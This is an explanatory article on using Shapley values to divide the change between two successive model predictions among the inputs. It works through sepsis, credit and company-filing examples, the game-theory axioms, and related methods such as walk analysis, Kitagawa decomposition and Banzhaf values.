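# Using Shapley values to explain the change between two successive predictions

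## The question of why a prediction changed

A predictive model turns a set of inputs into a number. A hospital model, for example, takes a patient's latest measurements and gives a probability of sepsis, the life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When the model runs again an hour later on new measurements, the probability usually changes, and a doctor may want to know which measurements changed it. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, are one way to divide this change among the inputs. Each input's contribution is the average effect of switching it from its old value to its new one, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched one at a time. The contributions add up exactly to the change in the prediction.

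Explaining why a prediction changed is different from explaining the prediction itself. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a method for patient monitors, gives the example of a patient with a 40% risk of sepsis. The patient is recovering if the monitor showed 70% an hour ago, but getting much worse if it showed 10%. An explanation of the 40% alone cannot distinguish these cases because it leaves out the earlier reading. *Delta-XAI*, a later project by the same research group, describes a harder case, in which a patient's risk climbs from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. The clinician wants to know why the risk fell, but standard methods applied to the 70% often highlight the measurements that drove the earlier climb, presumably because those measurements are still abnormal.

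The question also comes up outside hospitals. In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) give the example of a person whose credit score was very low a year ago and is now high. The person may have become richer, or the lender may have introduced a new scoring model. Banks face a larger version of the problem when they forecast their credit losses for regulators. From one annual forecast to the next, loans mature and new ones arrive, the economic scenario changes, and staff may revise the models and business assumptions. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) describe how to divide the difference between two such forecasts among everything that changed.

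In all these cases the contributions describe how the model computes its prediction. A rise in one blood measurement can account for 5 points of a rise in predicted risk even if the measurement is a symptom that no treatment should target. Budhathoki and colleagues describe the inputs as causing the output through the algorithm, regardless of the causal relationships outside the model.

### The change and the walks

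Call the model F. The earlier input is the full set of values that the model used at the first time step, and the later input is the full set at the second. The change, written Δ, is the later prediction minus the earlier one:

Δ = F(later input) − F(earlier input)

A hybrid input takes some of its values from the later time step and the rest from the earlier one. A walk starts at the earlier input and switches one feature at a time to its later value until it reaches the later input, so every stop between the two ends is a hybrid input. The analyst runs the model at each stop and credits each change in the prediction to the feature just switched. The changes along any walk sum to Δ because each starts where the previous one ended.

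According to Mei and Lin, practitioners in bank forecasting often explain a change in a prediction by changing the inputs one at a time in a single chosen order, a method called walk analysis. However, a different order generally gives different contributions.

A small invented model shows how. Let h, l and g be scores for a patient's heart rate, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and glucose, and let the predicted risk in percentage points be

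F = 5 + 2h + 3l + hl + 4g

At the first time step (h, l, g) is (1, 1, 2), and the risk is 5 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 8 = 19. At the second it is (3, 2, 2), and the risk is 5 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 31, so Δ = 12. Glucose supplies the largest single term of the later prediction, 8 of the 31 points, so it would feature prominently in an explanation of that prediction alone. But it contributed the same 8 points an hour earlier, so it played no part in the rise.

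If heart rate switches first, the hybrid input (3, 1, 2) gives a risk of 25, so heart rate gets 25 − 19 = 6. Switching lactate then raises the risk from 25 to 31, so lactate also gets 6. If lactate switches first, the hybrid input (1, 2, 2) gives a risk of 23, so lactate gets 23 − 19 = 4 and heart rate gets the remaining 8. Glucose gets 0 in every order.

| Order of switches | h | l | g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
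| h before l | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| l before h | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

The arithmetic is right on both walks, and they disagree because of the term hl. Heart rate alone raises the risk by 6 and lactate alone raises it by 4, for a total of 10, but the two together raise it by 12. The extra 2 points are an interaction, the part of a joint effect that appears only when both inputs have their new values. On each walk, the whole interaction goes to the input that switches last, because both new values are in place only then. If the model had no products or other joint terms, all the walks would agree.

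### Averaging over every order

Nothing about the patient determines which order is right. The model received both new values at once, and the analyst constructed the hybrid inputs on the walk. Budhathoki and colleagues call the dependence on order arbitrary for this reason, and they remove it by averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders.

That average is the Shapley value. Three inputs have six possible orders. Heart rate precedes lactate in three of them and follows it in the other three, so its contribution is the average of 6 and 8, which is 7. Lactate gets the average of 6 and 4, which is 5, and glucose gets 0. The averaging splits the 2-point interaction equally, so heart rate gets the 6 points it adds alone plus 1, and lactate gets the 4 it adds alone plus 1.

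Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the rule, gave a good example of why an even split is fair. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he imagines traders who each own a single glove, left or right. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With one trader of each kind, whoever arrives second completes the pair and seems to bring in the whole dollar. Averaged over the two possible orders of arrival, each trader gets 50 cents, and it is hard to see what argument either could give for more. The same reasoning applies to the 2 points that heart rate and lactate produce only together. Someone who knew that the lactate had risen first and made the heart speed up might have an argument for an uneven split, but the plain average leaves out that information by design.

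For calculation it helps to restate the average in the language of games. A player is anything that can switch from old to new as one unit; in the example the players are the three inputs. A coalition, S, is the set of players that already have their new values. Its worth, v(S), is the prediction on the hybrid input for that coalition, minus the earlier prediction. The empty coalition is worth 0 and the coalition of all players is worth Δ. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

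φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The second bracket is the effect of switching i when exactly the players in S have gone before it. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orders in which exactly the players in S precede i. The players in S can be arranged before i in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can be arranged after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Multiplying the two gives the number of such orders, which is then divided by n!, the number of all orders. Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, interprets the weight as the probability that the players ahead of i in a random order are exactly those in S.

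For heart rate the sum has four terms.

| Coalition before h switches | Worth before | Worth after | Effect of h | Weight | Effect × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | 4 | 12 | 8 | 1/6 | 4/3 |
| g | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| l and g | 4 | 12 | 8 | 1/3 | 8/3 |

The last column sums to 7, as before. The empty coalition counts twice as much as lactate alone because heart rate is equally likely to come first, second or third. When it comes first or last, only one coalition can precede it, and that coalition has a weight of one third. When it comes second, either lactate alone or glucose alone can precede it, so each has a weight of one sixth.

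Some papers make this visible by writing the weight as 1/n multiplied by one over the number of coalitions of size |S| that the other players can form. Kim and colleagues use this form in *DeltaSHAP*. Their formula is correct, but they mistakenly describe the second factor as the fraction of all orders in which S comes first. It is the fraction among orders that put i in position |S| + 1, and only the product of the two factors is the fraction of all orders.

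### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one way to arrive at the Shapley value. The other is to write down what a reasonable division should satisfy and see which rules survive. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the usual list of four requirements, or axioms, which for a change in a prediction come to this:

- Efficiency: the contributions of all players sum to Δ.
- Symmetry: two players that have the same effect on every coalition receive the same contribution.
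- Additivity: if one model is the sum of two others, a player's contribution under it is the sum of its contributions under the two.
- Dummy player: a player whose switch never alters the prediction, whoever has switched before it, receives nothing.

Shapley proved that the average over orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Serrano finds this surprising because none of the axioms, except perhaps the one about dummy players, hints at measuring what a player adds to a coalition.

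The dummy axiom gives glucose zero, because an input with the same value at both times cannot alter the prediction by "switching". Budhathoki and colleagues make this a separate requirement for any method that explains changes. In their example, a worker's wage changes between two years while the worker's education stays the same, so education contributed nothing to the change, however much it affects the wage. The dummy axiom also gives zero to an input that did change but that the model ignores.

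Because Shapley values are additive, an analyst can compute the contributions in the example one term at a time and then add them. The term 2h rises by 4, all due to heart rate, and the term 3l rises by 3, all due to lactate. The product hl rises by 5, from 1 to 6. If heart rate switches first, it is credited with 2 of those points and lactate with 3. If lactate switches first, it is credited with 1 and heart rate with 4. The averages are 3 for heart rate and 2 for lactate. The total contributions are therefore 4 + 3 = 7 for heart rate and 3 + 2 = 5 for lactate, the same as before.

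Additivity is also the axiom that is hardest to justify as fair. Serrano regards it as a mathematical property that mainly keeps the computation simple. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that one other condition can replace both additivity and the dummy axiom. If a player's effect on each coalition is the same in two games, the player must receive the same amount in both. For predictions, this means that if two models respond identically to the new heart rate on every hybrid input, heart rate must have the same contribution in both, however else the models differ. This seems a more natural requirement for an explanation, and the Shapley value is again the only method that satisfies it along with efficiency and symmetry.

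The name "efficiency" comes from economics, where it suggests that the players waste nothing by working together. Serrano points out that this reading holds only when merging two separate coalitions never loses value. That condition may not hold for predictions, because a falling heart rate can have a negative worth while a rising lactate has a positive one, and the two can partly cancel. For a change in a prediction, the axiom is only a statement about a sum and does not establish how useful that sum is to the person who asked.

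All four axioms also take the worth of each coalition as given. They determine how to divide Δ, but not whether running the model on hybrid inputs was the right way to calculate those worths.

### Where the method came from

Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to determine what a game is worth to each player before anyone plays, not to explain predictions. Game theory assumed that players could value every prospect they faced, and Shapley observed that these prospects should include having to play a game. The paper uses three axioms where later accounts use four, because one of its axioms covers both efficiency and the dummy player. By the 1967 paper with the gloves, Shapley was defining the value by adding players in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player receives the expected worth that they add to those already there.

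Other fields had already been dividing differences into parts, and in the simplest case they had arrived at the same average. By 1920, economists were using it to divide a change in spending into a price part and a quantity part. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two groups' rates, such as their death rates. Part of the difference comes from composition, since one population may be older, and part comes from the rates at each age. Her formula, reproduced in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025), multiplies each difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and each difference in rates by the average of the two compositions.

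Using those averaged weights is the same as averaging two walks. One walk switches composition first and measures its effect at the old rates, the other switches it second and measures its effect at the new rates, and the mean of the two is the effect at the average rate. The same holds for the product hl. Heart rate rose by 2 while lactate averaged 1.5, so heart rate contributed 2 × 1.5 = 3. Lactate rose by 1 while heart rate averaged 2, so lactate contributed 1 × 2 = 2. These are the shares that the Shapley value assigned for that term.

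Kitagawa also had a version with three components, which reports the interaction separately. For the patient, it would give 6 for heart rate, 4 for lactate and 2 for their interaction. This is arguably more informative, and with two changed inputs it adds only one number. With ten changed inputs there could be over a thousand numbers, which is a good practical reason to want a rule that divides the interactions among the individual inputs.

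In 1973 two economists, Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca, separately published a similar decomposition for the gap in average wages between two groups, without knowing of Kitagawa's paper. Their version uses linear regression, and Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's is a special case of it. Users of the Oaxaca–Blinder method typically pick one group as the reference and use its coefficients to measure the effect of workers' characteristics. This is a single walk, so the result depends on the order of the changes. Using the average of the two groups' coefficients instead gives Kitagawa's formula.

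The general problem had reached computer science by 2011, when *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* addressed how to attribute a change in a function's value to its variables. The paper takes its framework from the economics of cost sharing. It proves that only one method satisfies a particular set of axioms when the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. A multilinear function, such as the one in the sepsis example, is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed. The paper also shows that more than one method satisfies the axioms outside this class, so most models in use today still require a choice of method.

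## Taking the earlier input as the reference

A game must assign a worth to any set of players, but a model needs a value for every input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains that to turn a model into a game, the analyst must decide what the model receives in place of the absent players. For a change in a prediction, a natural choice is to keep absent players at their earlier values, as the worth v(S) defined above already does.

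The same game works for any number that depends on several inputs, even without a predictive model. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, apply it to business measures. In their example, the success rate of an online service falls within a minute from 50 of 70 requests (71.4%) to 100 of 150 (66.7%), although it rises in both of the service's data centres. The first centre goes from 40 of 50 to 45 of 50, and the second from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100. Each centre is a player. Switching only the first gives 55 of 70, or 78.6%, and switching only the second gives 95 of 150, or 63.3%. Averaged over the two orders of switching, the first centre contributes +5.2 points and the second −10.0, which add up to the fall of 4.8. The second centre lowered the overall rate because it handled five times as many requests as before and still failed more often than the first.

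*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the Shapley value of such a game Baseline Shapley. Its definition allows any fixed input as the reference, and here the reference is the earlier input. The paper does not subtract F(reference) from each worth, but the contributions are the same because they depend only on differences between worths.

### A different reference explains a different gap

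SHAP, the best-known framework for explaining predictions with Shapley values, usually compares a prediction with the average prediction over a dataset. In the common version, absent inputs take their values from randomly chosen members of the dataset. Chen and colleagues note that this is equivalent to computing Baseline Shapley against each member in turn and averaging the results. The contributions sum to the prediction minus the dataset's average prediction, and this difference generally isn't equal to Δ.

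The patient from the earlier example shows the difference. The later input was (h, l, g) = (3, 2, 2), with a risk of 31. Suppose the dataset consists of two other patients, A with (1, 1, 0) and B with (3, 2, 0).

| Reference | Gap explained | h | l | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input (1, 1, 2) | 31 − 19 = 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Patient A | 31 − 11 = 20 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Patient B | 31 − 23 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
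| Average over A and B | 31 − 17 = 14 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 8 |

Compared with the other two patients, this patient's risk is high mainly because of glucose. That correctly explains how the patient differs from the others, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what had changed in the last hour, since glucose had stayed the same.

A common criticism of Baseline Shapley is that the reference can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, with an all-zero reference. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if zero stands for male, but −10 if zero stands for female, even though the two versions of the model are equivalent. This objection is much weaker when the question is about a change between two predictions, because the earlier input is already the point of comparison.

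Zhou and colleagues recommend averaging over many references when a single one is noisy. For example, the earlier heart rate might have been a faulty reading from a loose sensor. The earlier prediction still used that reading, so its correction is part of why the prediction changed. Averaging over several past readings would reduce the noise, but the contributions would no longer sum to Δ.

### One Shapley value for each game

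Papers often justify Shapley explanations by citing the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem applies only once the game is fixed. Two analysts can explain the same prediction, both compute the Shapley value correctly, and still disagree because they filled in the absent inputs differently. In their survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that how to fill in absent inputs is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and they want researchers to report it.

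The choice can even undermine the axioms. One version of SHAP fills in absent inputs by averaging over the members of the dataset that match the inputs already present. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that predicts y² and ignores its other input, x. Nearly all the data have (x, y) equal to (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and a very rare case has (5, 5). The prediction for the rare case is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5, leaving about 22.5 to divide between the inputs. The only case with x = 5 also has y = 5, so fixing x alone raises the expected prediction to 25, just as fixing y does. Each input therefore gets about 11.25, although the model never uses x. The dummy axiom still holds for the game, since x affects the worths, but it fails for the model, which is what people usually care about.

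The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on real data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the version of SHAP that conditions on matching cases also gave contributions to the other seven, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. However, some of Baseline Shapley's hybrid inputs may describe patients who could not exist.

### The axioms that single out Baseline Shapley

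To get a uniqueness result that covers the choice of game, Sundararajan and Najmi state the axioms in terms of the model and the two inputs. Efficiency, symmetry, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and the dummy axiom are then no longer enough, because infinitely many methods satisfy all four when inputs can take continuous values. They add two more:

- Affine scale invariance: changing an input's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not alter the contributions.
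- Demand monotonicity: if raising an input never lowers the prediction, then a higher later value for that input never lowers its contribution.

Under some minor technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six. Sundararajan and Najmi leave efficiency out of their final list, perhaps because they regard it as part of the problem's definition, but the result needs it, because a method that gave every input zero would satisfy the other five.

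Their proof reduces the problem to one that economists had already solved, namely how to share a cost among people with different demands. First they shift every input so that its earlier value is zero, and flip the sign of any input that fell. Affine scale invariance guarantees that this leaves the contributions alone. In the example, let a, b and c be the rises in heart rate, lactate and glucose. Substituting h = 1 + a, l = 1 + b and g = 2 + c turns the model into

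F = 19 + 3a + 4b + ab + 4c

which gives 19 when nothing has risen and 31 when a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. Next they write the model as the difference of two functions that never fall when an input rises. They can always do this by adding a steep enough linear function and subtracting it again, provided that the model's slopes are bounded. Each of the two functions is now a cost-sharing problem, for which Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin had proved that only one method satisfies the axioms. By linearity, the contributions for the original model are the differences between the two sets of cost shares.

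The result is only as convincing as its axioms. With a proportionality axiom in place of demand monotonicity, the unique method is integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs together along a straight line. The theorem also covers only methods that use just the model and the two inputs, so it does not settle whether an analyst should use further information, such as which measurement affects which.

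### Unchanged inputs and reversed time

An unchanged input gets a Shapley value of zero, as glucose did. If input i has the same value at both times, the hybrid inputs for S ∪ {i} and S are identical, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 0 for every S. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, so it is also 0. This holds for any model that returns the same output for the same input.

Unchanged inputs also don't affect how Δ is divided among the others. If we delete an unchanged input i from every possible order, each order of the remaining players appears equally often, and their effects along each walk stay the same. Only the inputs that changed therefore need to be players. When 6 of 40 inputs have changed, the game has 64 coalitions instead of about a trillion.

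Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this property on purpose. Someone refused a loan may only want to hear about things they can change, such as their education. The lender can choose a reference that matches the applicant on everything else, so that those inputs get zero. In a comparison over time, this happens automatically for fixed characteristics such as place of birth, but not for age.

The second property is that reversing time flips the sign of every contribution. Let N be the set of all players, and let w be the worth in the reversed game, which starts at the later input and switches players back to their earlier values. Once the players in S have switched back, only the players outside S still have their later values, so

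w(S) = v(N \ S) − v(N)

Now let T be the set of players that are neither i nor in S. The effect of switching i back after the players in S is

w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) = v(T) − v(T ∪ {i})

This is the negative of the effect of switching i forward after the players in T. The two effects have the same weight, because T has n − |S| − 1 members and the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! stays the same when |S| and n − |S| − 1 are swapped. As S runs over every coalition without i, so does T. Every term in the sum therefore reappears with the opposite sign.

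If the features are switched in a fixed order, their contributions to a change and to its reversal may not cancel. With heart rate always first, the rise in risk from 19 to 31 gives heart rate 6 and lactate 6. If the patient then returns to the earlier state, switching heart rate first takes the risk from 31 to 23, so heart rate gets −8 and lactate gets −4. The patient is back in the original state, but the contributions add up to −2 for heart rate and +2 for lactate. The Shapley values for heart rate and lactate do cancel, since they are 7 and 5 for the rise and −7 and −5 for the return.

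### How interactions are shared

In the rewritten model, the 2-point interaction between heart rate and lactate is the term ab, which the Shapley value splits equally. The rule for larger groups is similar. Define the surplus of a group as its worth minus the surpluses of all the smaller groups inside it, where the surplus of a single player is just its own worth. For three players, this means subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise surpluses from the worth of the trio. The Shapley value divides each surplus equally among the members of its group:

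φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over every group T that includes i, and d(T) is the surplus of T.

To see why, suppose a game contains only the surplus d(T) of one group T. A coalition is worth d(T) if it includes every member of the group and 0 otherwise, so the last member to switch gets the whole amount. In a random order each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets d(T) / |T| on average, and non-members get nothing. The full game is the sum of such games, one for each group, so by additivity its Shapley values are the sums of these shares. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a paper on measuring interactions, the Shapley value is also the only linear method that divides every surplus this way.

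Sometimes these surpluses are large. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) used a language model to classify companies by industry from short descriptions. For a company described only as a leading marketplace, the model gave a 16% probability that it was in finance. Adding the word "AI" alone lowered this to 3%, adding "lending" instead raised it to 82%, and adding both gave 33%. The separate effects are −13 and +66 points, but the combined effect is only +17, so the surplus is −36. Each word gets half of it, giving −31 for "AI" and +48 for "lending". More than half of the contribution of "AI" comes from the rule for splitting the surplus.

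*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, the 2011 paper on attribution, helps to identify which axioms are needed to justify an equal split. Suppose a method is additive, ignores inputs that do not matter between the two endpoints, and never gives a negative contribution to an input that rose if the model's output never falls as that input rises. For multilinear functions such as the one in the example, these requirements only imply that the contributions are some weighted average of those from the walks. Heart rate could still get anything from none to all of the 2 points. The equal split follows only after adding affine scale invariance and anonymity, which requires that relabelling the inputs makes no difference.

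An analyst might instead divide the surplus in proportion to how far each input moved. Heart rate rose by 2 and lactate by 1, so heart rate would get two thirds. But measuring lactate in a unit ten times smaller would make its rise 10, and lactate would then get most of the surplus. Dividing the surplus in proportion to the separate effects, 6 and 4, avoids the problem with units and gives heart rate a total of 7.2 and lactate 4.8. This violates additivity, since working through the model term by term gives 7 and 5. Someone who shares Serrano's view that additivity is mainly a mathematical convenience may not mind this violation.

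A better argument against the proportional rule is that its attributions don't cancel when the inputs return to their earlier values. On the return, the separate effects are −8 for heart rate and −6 for lactate, so the rule divides the fall of 12 into about −6.9 and −5.1. Over the round trip, it therefore attributes about +0.3 to heart rate and −0.3 to lactate, even though the prediction is back where it started.

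More generally, suppose heart rate always gets a fixed fraction α of its surplus with lactate. On the way up it gets 6 + 2α. On the way down the surplus is again +2, because the separate effects sum to −14 and the total is −12, so heart rate gets −8 + 2α. The two cancel only if α = 1/2. The same algebra works for any two changed inputs that interact, so an equal split is the only fixed split for which each input's attributions cancel when the change is reversed.

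This is a good reason to prefer equal division when nothing is known beyond the model and the two inputs. Equal division is still a convention, because nothing in the model assigns one of the 2 points to heart rate and the other to lactate. An analyst who prefers not to split them can report interactions separately. The Shapley–Taylor index, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* also covers, can give each pair of inputs its own entry, so the example becomes 6, 4 and 2. With ten changed inputs, the index would have 55 entries and would still divide the surpluses of larger groups equally among the pairs within them.

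### A company's earlier filing as the reference

Chen and Guo also applied Baseline Shapley to the risk disclosures in US companies' annual 10-K filings. The players were the headings under which a company groups its risks, and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 scored the text. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 filing and Wells Fargo's 2024 filing both scored 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, with an empty document as the reference. For Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, credit risks contributed 4.04 points and market and liquidity risks contributed 2.75.

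For the shoe company Crocs, the reference was its 2020 filing and the later input was its 2021 filing. The relative score averaged 5.33 over 30 runs, on a scale from −10 to 10 where a positive number means the later filing describes more risk.

| Heading | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Financial and accounting | 2.80 |
| Company and strategy | 1.84 |
| Supply chain | 1.04 |
| International operations | 0.24 |
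| Products | 0.11 |
| Economy | −0.70 |

Chen and Guo attribute the two largest contributions to Crocs's acquisition of the footwear brand HEYDUDE and the debt that came with it. The economy heading had a negative contribution because the pandemic had become less of a threat. The heading still described risks in 2021, so adding it to an empty document should raise the score. Its contribution is negative only because the 2020 version, used as the reference, described worse risks.

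The new reference also required a different way of scoring. GPT-5.2 tended to give every filing a high score, as it did for the two banks, so subtracting one year's score from the other's could hide the change. Chen and Guo instead asked it to compare the 2020 filing directly with each hybrid document. They requested each comparison separately because, when they requested them all at once, the model rated one year as riskier and gave every coalition the same sign. The calculation took a little over two minutes on average, compared with about 10 seconds for Silicon Valley Bank.

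Chen and Guo therefore explain the function "risk compared with the 2020 filing", which already contains the reference, so the 5.33 is not a difference between two separate predictions. The empty coalition is worth 0 only if GPT-5.2 finds no difference when it compares the 2020 filing with itself, as the instructions imply it should. The proof of sign reversal does not apply either, because swapping the filings changes the function as well as the inputs. A language model that rates one document 5 points riskier than another may not rate the second 5 points safer than the first. Chen and Guo did not score the 2021 Crocs filing against an empty document, so their results cannot show how much of the difference from the bank examples is due to the reference and how much to the new instructions.

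## What the efficiency property guarantees and what it leaves open

The efficiency axiom holds for Shapley values because it already holds for every walk. To prove this, take any walk with n players. Let F₀ be the earlier prediction, F₁ the prediction after one switch, and so on up to Fₙ, the later prediction. The player that switches at step k gets Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁, and the steps add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) = Fₙ − F₀ = Δ

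Every prediction between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Now let cᵢ(w) be the amount that player i gets on walk w. The Shapley value of i is the average of cᵢ(w) over all n! walks, so

Σᵢ φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_w Σᵢ cᵢ(w) = (1/n!) × n! × Δ = Δ

The proof requires only that every walk start at the earlier prediction and end at the later one, so it holds for any model, from a neural network to a spreadsheet. As Mei and Lin point out, contributions averaged over a few randomly chosen walks also sum exactly to Δ, so even rough estimates of the Shapley values can have the correct total.

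The sum is a useful check for missing inputs. If an analyst leaves out an input that changed, the walks end at a hybrid that still has the old value of that input, and the contributions usually don't add up to Δ.

### What the other axioms add

Every walk is efficient, and so is any weighted average of walks, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer Shapley values to a walk in one chosen order. In the patient example, several other rules also divide the 12 points exactly, and each violates a different axiom.

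| Rule | h | l | g | Sum | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all inputs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Dummy player |
| Heart rate always first | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | Symmetry |
| Proportional to separate effects | 7.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 12 | Additivity |
| Undo each change alone | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 | Efficiency |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | None |

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, showed how the axioms narrow the choice of rule. If a rule is linear, gives nothing to dummy players, and never gives a negative amount in a game where extra switches never lower the worth, then the amount it gives a player must be a weighted sum of that player's effects on different coalitions, with no negative weights. Adding efficiency leaves only weighted averages of the amounts given by different walks. Adding symmetry gives every walk the same weight, which produces the Shapley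 value.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms single out the Shapley value even if they are applied only to the game in question, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these, rather than to every conceivable game. A subgame is the same game with some players unable to affect the worth. This result bears on additivity, which may seem irrelevant to a doctor with one model and one patient because it compares contributions under different models.

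For the patient, the axioms give attributions of 7 and 5 using only the full game and the subgames for heart rate alone and lactate alone, without reference to any other model. Subtracting both subgames from the full game leaves only the 2-point interaction, which symmetry splits equally.

### Four rules on a product

The rules differ more when an effect needs several inputs at once. Suppose F = xyz and the input moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Δ is 1, but the prediction stays at 0 until all three inputs have switched. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by removing inputs, covers four rules that an analyst could use here.

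| Rule | Each input gets | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one input alone | 0 | 0 |
| Undo one input alone | 1 | 3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |

Changing x alone leaves the prediction at 0 because y and z are still 0. Once all three have changed, reverting x alone takes the prediction from 1 back to 0, so x gets credit for the full change of 1, and so do y and z.

The Banzhaf value, which generalises a measure of power in voting, averages a player's effect over all coalitions of the other players, with equal weights:

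ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Four coalitions can precede x: the empty coalition, y alone, z alone, and y with z. Adding x has an effect of 1 only for the last coalition, so the Banzhaf value of x is 1/4. The Shapley value uses the same four effects but gives the coalition of y and z a weight of 1/3.

All four rules satisfy symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom. According to *Explaining by Removing*, efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from the other three. The gaps also widen as the number of inputs grows. For a product of ten inputs, undoing them one at a time gives a sum of 10, while the Banzhaf values sum to 10/512, or about 0.02.

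*The Shapley Value*, a set of teaching slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same game to show why a division rule needs weights at all. Every player is essential, so each could claim the whole amount, but there isn't enough to pay them all. This is a decisive reason for weights when there is money to divide. An explanation doesn't pay anyone, and it is true of each input that the prediction would still be 0 if that input had not changed. A sum of 3 is a problem only if the numbers are read as parts of Δ.

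The Banzhaf value has its own advantage, which *Explaining by Removing* calls 2-efficiency. If an analyst merges two players into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. Merging x and y leaves two players, each with a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is also the sum of the separate Banzhaf values of x and y. The merged player's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of x and y sum to 2/3. With Shapley values, treating two blood pressure readings as one input may therefore reduce their joint contribution, even though the total still comes to Δ.

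### Changes that cancel

Large contributions can sum to zero. Suppose a skin sensor reads too high in a warm room, and the model subtracts a term for room temperature to correct for it. If the room warms up while the patient stays the same, the sensor reading might contribute +5 points and the room temperature −5. These correctly sum to the change in the prediction, which is 0. A system that generates explanations only when the prediction changes would not show either contribution.

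*Explainable AI needs formalization* uses the term suppressor for an input, like the room temperature, that has no statistical association with the outcome but that the model uses to remove noise from another input. Shapley values, integrated gradients and many other methods give suppressors contributions, which the paper treats as a fault. The −5 correctly describes what the model computed, but it is a fault if the reader takes it to mean that a warm room is good for the patient.

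Cancellation also makes percentage shares unreliable. If two inputs contribute +5 and −5, the change is 0 and their shares are undefined. If they contribute +5 and −4.9, the change is 0.1 and the shares are 5,000% and −4,900%. Even moderate cancellation gives odd results. In the online-service example from Zhou and colleagues, the second data centre accounts for 210% of the fall in the success rate and the first for −110%. It's better to report the contributions in their original units, next to Δ.

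### Probabilities and log-odds

The contributions sum to the change in whatever number the analyst chose as the model's output. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the probability, and then convert them to p. When a patient's risk goes from 10% to 40%, the odds go from 1/9 to 2/3, a sixfold increase. Contributions computed on log-odds therefore sum to ln 6, or about 1.79, rather than to the 30 percentage points that the doctor sees.

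Suppose the new heart rate triples the odds and the new lactate doubles them. On the log-odds scale, they contribute 1.10 and 0.69, with no interaction. On the probability scale, heart rate alone raises the risk from 10% to 25%, lactate alone raises it to 18.2%, and together they raise it to 40%. The separate effects are 15 and 8.2 points, so the change of scale has created an interaction of 6.8 points. The Shapley values are 18.4 points for heart rate and 11.6 for lactate. Converting each log-odds contribution to percentage points separately, starting from 10%, would leave the 6.8 points unassigned.

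A shortcut is to multiply all the log-odds contributions by 30/1.79. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* uses this kind of rescaling to pass contributions through a chain of models, and proves that the contributions still sum to the change in the final output. In the example above, the rescaled contributions match the Shapley values on the probability scale to one decimal place, but in other cases they can be badly wrong. Suppose a patient's risk starts at 50%. Changing input A alone lowers it to 40%, changing input B alone raises it to 90%, and changing both raises it to 96%.

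| Scale | A switches first | A switches second | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −10 | +6 | −2 |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | +0.98 | +0.29 |

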